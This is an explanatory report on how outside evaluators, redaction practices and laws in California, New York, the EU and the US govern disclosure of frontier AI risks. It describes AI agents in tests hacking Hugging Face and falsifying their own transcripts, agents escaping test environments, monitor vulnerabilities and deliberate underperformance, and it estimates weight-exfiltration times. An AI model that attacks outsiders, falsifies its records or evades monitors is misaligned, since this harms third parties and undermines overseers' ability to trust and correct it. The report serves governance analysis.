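OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information other than the scope and terms of the investigation. It limited quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30 extracts, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and removed details of how the main model was trained and used. METR said no other redaction was important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

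The public report was 91 pages long. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen that account beforehand, so their report does not confirm it.

### Who controls what inspectors publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw contract language, used in some AI companies' agreements, that can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information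 without consent.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

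These positions are closer to the public promises than they may appear, because an evaluator can control its conclusions without having the right to publish a company's secrets. But an unsupported conclusion is easy to dismiss, so a company that can remove evidence from a report has considerable influence over how persuasive the report is, even if it doesn't change the conclusions.

The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch evaluators as they worked. That might prevent theft, but staff would probably speak less freely about safety problems with a colleague present. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits.

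More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that the letter also says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work. METR has no such income at risk, but it could still lose its access.

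### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (2026), it added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers were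 accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The researchers rejected this explanation. In posts collected in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and said he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining employees would now hesitate to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

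Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because OpenAI has kept its findings private and the researchers know only what the company told them. The case shows that secrets can leak through staff who assist an inspection as well as through the inspectors, if OpenAI is right, or that a company punished its staff for cooperating, if the researchers are. Either way, OpenAI employees questioned by an assessor now have a new reason to say as little as possible. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would make such reticence less likely and a real violation easier to prove.

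### Terms for embedded evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information instead, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

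A month later OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes their terms at length. The most detailed are for Apollo Research, which will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the developer's safeguards would detect this. These terms differ from Anthropic's for METR, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026).

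| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six, with company computers and office space | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope |
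| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, including questions that Apollo could not assess |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether models could think in a form that people cannot read, and had to accept the companies' answers. Because of Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture, an evaluator may still have to accept the company's answer to this question.

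OpenAI added a condition that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumour and misunderstanding. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing account out of a report by refusing to confirm it, although Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

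OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

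OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they break this pledge because they are short, restrict whom assessors can talk to, and assign nobody to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers agree. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase that balances deep access against security and confidentiality in a field with no standard rules yet.

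Anthropic's other evaluators also have much less freedom than METR. The company has designed three levels of access. At the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. At the third, they also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first level. It is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Starting new evaluators with little access is a sensible way to limit leaks, but an evaluator that wants more access then needs Anthropic's approval to publish its early findings, and Anthropic also decides whether to grant that access.

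### Evidence too sensitive to publish

Anthropic made its heaviest redactions in a METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The size of that speedup affects how soon dangerous abilities will arrive and how much time people will have to prepare safeguards. The study was separate from the embedded arrangement. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR examined performance data for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

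METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

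Readers have little chance of narrowing that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

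The same inspection showed how much a redacted report can leave out without being false. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

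Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the causes of the speedup would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a stronger argument than ordinary commercial secrecy provides, because a faster race would harm everyone.

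Companies also have reason to limit what assessors hold. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing more because it is too early to rely on auditors' verdicts when the science of loss of control has no settled methods. A financial auditor can certify accounts without publishing every receipt, since other accountants know what the check involved. But when METR certifies that AI research has doubled its pace, other scientists need the data to tell whether the method was sound.

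Cotra and McCandlish are both persuasive, partly because they are discussing different audiences. McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the causes of the speedup from the public and from rivals, but not from a second team of experts, who could examine the same data at Anthropic and report whether they reach the same estimate. A few more people would learn the secrets, but the public would no longer have to rely on one organisation's word.

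METR's wide range also matters for agreements to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could simply tell rivals whether a firm is keeping to an agreed pace. But after 11 weeks with internal data, METR's highest estimate of the change in Anthropic's pace was still more than two and a half times its lowest. An evaluator could not reliably say whether a firm was complying unless the agreement limited something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training.

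### How dependence on access affects judgement

Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR has said that its own need for good relationships with companies influenced both the offer of a silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report and how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the report's main question, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

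The Hugging Face investigators also worried that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident. They acknowledged that this worry had influenced decisions in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell how much milder the report became. The influence probably works in the same direction each time, so more voluntary inspections would not cancel it out.

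These cases show that inspectors with access find things that companies have missed or left out of their publications. METR found new vulnerabilities in a three-week test of Anthropic's monitors, and it found more at OpenAI in October, in a similar test carried out with Redwood. But nobody can use these cases to estimate how often companies hide serious problems, because companies with serious problems to hide have less reason to let inspectors in.

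The inspections also have not been tested against a company determined to deceive. OpenAI assured the investigators that the Hugging Face transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redactions. They discovered how incomplete the first collection was because OpenAI also gave them the contents of the message board, and they could fill the gap because OpenAI invited them back. It was not obliged to do either. If the inspection had ended after the two days originally planned, the investigators would have had to publish a report without firm conclusions, and without knowing that agents had falsified their own records.

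## What laws and commitments make developers reveal or let them withhold

The inspections at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made some disclosure compulsory, and the laws they wrote show how much secrecy they would accept.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and adds duties for the most advanced. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter the European Commission (2025) released in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea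 avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework, and summaries of its risk assessments for each new model it releases | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports, whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and, on request, details of a model's design, tests and safeguards |
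| Grounds for withholding from the public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Who can act on a breach | The state's Attorney General, in court | The Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

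For a developer with yearly sales of €10 billion, the maximum penalty is €300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in most respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the law and can write detailed rules, so New York could later demand fuller disclosure without passing another law.

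### Risks from models used inside the company

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in a published framework how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will evade the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials with a specific need may read the summary, and it is exempt from the state's public-records law.

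An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the change among the bill's amendments, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final text's stated reason for the secrecy is that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

That is a good reason to hide a monitor's blind spots, but a weaker one for hiding a developer's overall conclusion about whether its own agents could start a rogue deployment. METR published such a conclusion about four companies together, and California could have asked each developer for its own.

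The Office also depends on what the developer decides to put in the summary. SB 53 doesn't give the Office power to read the full assessment, test the model or question the staff who wrote the assessment. Because summaries arrive every three months, one could describe a model the company has already replaced.

European officials can ask for more, because the Code commits developers to keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, tests, test results and safeguards, and to give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The office could use these descriptions to check whether a model can reason in a form that people cannot read, a check that Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be unable to make.

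New York's law also requires developers to address internal use and permits redactions for reasons including trade secrets, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

### Which incidents a developer has to report

The two sets of rules differ most over events that do limited damage but reveal a serious danger. California requires a report within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved.

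| Event | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies its own weights out of secure storage | Reportable if someone dies or is injured as a result | Five days |
| A model carries out a cyberattack | Reportable if the harm is catastrophic, or if losing control of the model causes death or injury | Five days, if the breach is serious |
| A model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same conditions | Two days |
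| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Reportable if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No separate deadline |

California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's four break-ins fell far below both thresholds, and the company reported no injuries, so it probably would not have had to tell California about any of them. An attack that reached a security company's database looks much more like a serious breach under the Code, which has a five-day reporting deadline.

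The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case under California's statute, because the agents' falsified transcripts could count as deceiving the developer. The test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But somebody would still have to show that such small falsifications had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the statute provides no way to measure that increase.

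A high threshold spares officials many trivial reports, but it also means they will mostly hear about loss of control after it has hurt someone. The Code calls for an analysis of each serious incident's root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed, no later than 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. It also calls for patterns among related near misses. METR and Redwood investigated similar questions at OpenAI, but under the Code the developer writes the analysis itself.

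The public sees very little of what developers report. From January 2027, California will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. If developers have reported only deaths, injuries and catastrophes, readers will not be able to tell from a total of zero how often agents escape from tests.

### Who checks what a developer removes

A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than the silent removals that METR accepted in its Frontier Risk Report. The full version gives the Attorney General something to examine if a dispute arises.

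Nobody has to examine it before then. The law does not assign an official to compare the two versions, and a reader who suspects that a company has called an embarrassing result a trade secret cannot sue, because only the Attorney General can bring a case. An outside assessor who had already seen the full document could compare them with little further loss of secrecy, and state whether each redaction fitted one of the legal grounds. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to have assessors check redactions.

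The same law makes a developer liable for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer could easily break a commitment to "test for autonomous replication before internal use", so it may instead write that it "considers a range of risks", which is almost impossible to break.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information without letting that protection hinder enforcement. According to a critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the balance favours companies. Officials may disclose information only when this is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, while a company can often block access simply by claiming that something is a trade secret.

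The criticism predates the procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, which weaken part of it. In formal proceedings, the Commission can now require a company to identify the exact passages it considers secret and set a deadline for doing so. More importantly, a confidentiality claim limits what the Commission can share, and the new rules give the Commission broad rights to inspect for itself. The criticism remains strong with regard to public access, because a company risks little by marking too much as secret.

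### What the European Commission can now demand

Before August 2026, European officials could examine an advanced model only if its developer agreed. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its models in May, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer. A Commission spokesman said the EU would get access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By September, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that the agency was testing both Anthropic's model and OpenAI's. The timing suggests that the new powers helped, though Anthropic might have agreed without them.

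*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, or to check a developer's compliance when its documents are not enough to judge it. The European Commission can appoint independent experts. Under the July rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more.

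On paper, this is deeper access than any company has voluntarily given an outside assessor. With the weights, experts could fine-tune the model to counter any deliberate underperformance. But the rules limit the Commission to access that suits the evaluation's purpose, so a question about one safeguard would not justify taking a copy of the whole model.

The Commission can order a company to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Otherwise the company could read the test questions. But switching off the logs can endanger the company's own secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging every operation, because a log may be the only way to discover that an evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, has copied something. Having a third party store the log, and open it only after a suspected theft, would meet both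 needs.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must also consider their independence, including any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and the other assessors with the most experience inside AI companies all have recent agreements with those companies. The rules do not automatically exclude such experts, but a strict reading would leave only people who have never done this work.

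The regulation also covers evidence against one company that contains another company's secrets. The accused company has a right to defend itself, so its outside lawyers and technical experts can read most documents in full, provided that they do not pass them on. Any of them who takes a job with the accused company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have the files. These assurances are less effective at protecting algorithmic secrets, because a person can remember them without the files.

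### Whether the law covers a test

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. This exemption matters for autonomous risk because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outsiders during tests. MLex (2026) reported that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment and did not.

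A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said in October that the Commission would not apply the rules while a model was being tested, but would apply them if the model left the test environment and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. This approach lets officials act after an escape, but it is much less useful for preventing one, because a developer can't know in advance which of its tests will end up falling under the rules.

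The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, which would give officials a basis for examining the model before anything went wrong. They intend to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, considers this too uncertain. He thinks the danger begins when a capable model exists, whether or not anyone can buy it, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

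A third route relies on duties that developers of the most advanced models already have. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks from developing such models, and to report serious incidents. On this view, the Commission could ask whether the company had assessed the risk of running the test, without having to prove that the test itself was covered. The strength of this argument may depend on whether the model in each incident was already on sale, because the exemption protects only models that are not.

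According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026, though it may wait until January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources describe the possible violation as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which resembles the third route. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked for information and is studying the answers, which it received on 24 November.

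Beyond fines, the July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the European market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office could not keep a model off the market. Although the regulation provides the legal power, his practical doubt is harder to answer, since people in Europe might still reach a banned model over the internet. A sales ban would also do little about a model that its developer uses only internally in California.

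### The White House accord and the states

The US federal government has chosen promises over legal duties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent external auditor should also check them, and a board committee should receive everyone's reports.

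The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards together. Under the four layers, an auditor's findings go to the board, with no provision for a regulator or the public to see them.

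Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They will therefore choose their auditors before they have settled what the auditors should check. If the standards later leave out some kinds of access, the auditors will have little basis for insisting on them.

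"Independent" is another term without an agreed meaning. The EU's Code requires an independent assessor to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, would struggle to meet that definition because of its business ties to Anthropic. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a company that sells accredited AI audits asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the accord does not provide one.

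The accord is voluntary, so it does not displace the state laws. Trump threatened them more directly in December 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York completed its law three months after the order.

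California and New York have both prepared for federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own, and Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can approve federal alternatives too. Congress could therefore undo much of what the states require by overriding their laws with weaker disclosure rules.

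### What rivals may tell each other

Companies that want to slow AI development together need to know something about each other's progress. Competition law makes sharing that information risky, because rivals that exchange plans can more easily restrict what they sell and keep prices high. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

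The suit could make company lawyers more cautious about the regular meetings on standards that the White House accord calls for. The suit's claims are only allegations, however, and publicly supporting a policy is very different from making a secret deal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

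Two companies could tell each other how an agent escaped from a test without agreeing to sell less. But Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement requires companies to promise to go slower, which is much closer to what competition law forbids, even if they learn little about each other. Guidance that protected only the exchange of safety information would not protect that promise.

### What employees may reveal

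Employees often know about problems that never reach an official summary, and their contracts usually forbid them to talk. SB 53 overrides such contracts in some cases. It protects disclosures by employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

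The protection depends on whom the employee tells. California's list includes the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem, but not outside assessors. Whatever the truth about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, this part of SB 53 would not have protected a disclosure to METR, even about a real catastrophic danger.

Non-employees who work inside a company have a similar problem, because the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections while amending the bill. An embedded evaluator who sees something alarming must therefore rely on the publication terms in an agreement that the developer helped write.

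The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for technology workers and can interview a company's staff during investigations (Fortune, 2026). The Code lists, as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk, a policy of not retaliating against staff who give information to authorities when they have good reason to think it true.

Sending whistleblowers to officials limits leaks to rivals and the press. This works only if the officials understand what they hear and act on it, and the AI Office was hiring just 38 more people in July to monitor companies around the world. If the law also protected disclosures to approved assessors, whistleblowers could report to people able to recognise a flawed monitor from an engineer's description. The assessors would need the same duty of secrecy as the officials.

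### How much developers disclose in practice

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent the first formal requests under the EU's new powers on 29 August. They went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about complying. A clear duty to publish was therefore not enough for dozens of developers while nobody could fine them. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies did publish, and the summaries mainly serve copyright holders.

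The AI Office sent a separate set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation to developers it has not named. A false or misleading answer can lead to a fine, so these replies should be more reliable than answers to a voluntary questionnaire like METR's. The public can compare the two sets of answers only if the Commission publishes some of what it learns.

The public has often learned about serious incidents from the companies themselves. After an agent broke into another company, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". His complaint does not prove that a developer missed a deadline, because incident reports under the Code go to the AI Office rather than to members of Parliament. But it shows that confidential reports do little to help elected politicians decide whether the law is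 strong enough.

Published statements can also be accurate and still leave a false impression. For example, Anthropic's public statement in August about how much AI was speeding up its research did not contradict the less reassuring estimate it kept private. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A prosecutor would have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk, that it misled people and that its wording was unreasonable. Few cases are likely to meet all three conditions, so the ban mainly deters outright falsehoods.

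Companies sometimes publish more than any law requires, particularly when they want to influence a rule. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The yardstick they suggested was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words, or parts of words, that actually came next, then

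perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own figures and offering to collaborate. Rivals can learn roughly how advanced a model is from a single number of this kind, but not how its maker trained it. Such a number would also be much easier to check than METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

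Kaplan doubted that perplexity was the right measure to limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could also submit a version whose later training had made it worse at prediction. Checking that the hashes match would expose that switch, but perplexity would still not be a good measure of whether the model might escape control.

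## Scenarios, war games and expert estimates of how open AI research should be

Current laws let developers keep most of their research secret. Some people want developers to publish nearly all of it, while others want much stricter secrecy. Which policy is better depends largely on events that haven't happened yet, such as a state stealing a model that can do AI research. Philosophers, forecasters and game designers have tried to judge in advance which would be better.

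### Bostrom on short-term and long-term effects

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly released all their code and published their ideas freely. He expected the short-term effects to be mostly good, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use the best existing techniques. He also expected them to be small, because the leading companies already published much of their work.

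The effect on progress over several years is less certain. A rule that forced every company to publish could make research less profitable, because competitors would get the results for free. A company that published by choice would probably speed up progress, since researchers elsewhere would spend less time duplicating its work.

Bostrom's main long-term worry is that openness would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader may be unable to pause without losing its lead. He imagines an AI that is complete except for a method of controlling it, which will take another six months to design and test. A developer nine months ahead could do that work and still finish first. If openness had cut its lead to three months, a less careful rival would overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe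 AI runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

On the other hand, openness would let outsiders work on safety. Bostrom suggests they might help more with safety than with capability, because developers can deceive themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than a company's staff do.

He therefore judges openness separately for each kind of information. In his view, developers should share safety methods as long as this doesn't reveal too much else, and they should generally be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Publishing code and scientific results could be harmless while advanced AI is far off but dangerous once it is close. A developer could publish early and stop later, so early openness wouldn't guarantee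 that it would share the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom gives no probabilities and calls his analysis preliminary. His argument about pausing applies mainly when each developer has to decide alone. If an agreement limited every developer's speed, the leader could pause for six months without depending on its lead.

### Four options under an agreement with China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A. In this scenario, which runs to 2040, the United States and China regulate AI jointly and raise a shared limit on its capabilities step by step. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as a proposal rather than a prediction. It aims to replace a race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development.

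The project compared four ways of handling research. In the first three, finished models still go to separate data centres that serve the public. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Option | What else leaves the research site | Who can examine a safety case | Share of algorithmic advances that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
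| Publish nearly all research | Code, results and the AI systems' written reasoning, but not the weights or much of the training data | Anyone | About 67% |
| Release filtered reports | Reports approved by both governments, and researchers who come and go | People on site, and the public as far as redactions allow | About 47% |
| Seal researchers inside | Almost nothing | People on site | About 14% |
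| Stop large-scale research | Nothing | Nobody, since there are no new models | None, since there are no new advances |

The project recommends the first option, under which each research site would keep three databases. The first database would hold the weights, some of the data and some training settings, and no person could read it directly. The second would hold code, prompts and the AI systems' reasoning, and people on site could read it. The third would be public and would record everything that entered or left the site. Anyone could request material from the second database, or ask an AI to search it and write a report, and the answer would become public. Outsiders could also buy computing time and run experiments on unfinished models.

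Under the second option, American and Chinese auditors would work on site and write reports for people outside. The third option would also keep the researchers and auditors from leaving or sending messages, because people can memorise algorithms. Governments would then have to trust the auditors almost completely, since so little information would reach anyone who could check their judgement. The fourth option requires only declarations of computing power and physical inspections, with no access to code.

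### How long a thief would need

The first option depends on letting information out while keeping the weights in. The project proposes limiting all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, with users bidding for shares of that capacity. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes and take about 23 days to send out at the full rate. A thief who rounded the weights to cut their storage size to a quarter would need about six days and get a somewhat worse model.

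The cap therefore delays theft but doesn't prevent it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, gives a much longer time, decades, for stealing the weights over the network. Stealing a two-terabyte file would take 20 years only if the thief were limited to about 0.3% of the capacity. That is possible, because everything sent out becomes public and a buyer who took most of the capacity would attract attention. But the protection would then depend on somebody recognising disguised weights among the published data.

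The cap barely restricts the flow of ideas, because one megabyte a second adds up to 86 gigabytes a day, enough for the code of many very large programs.

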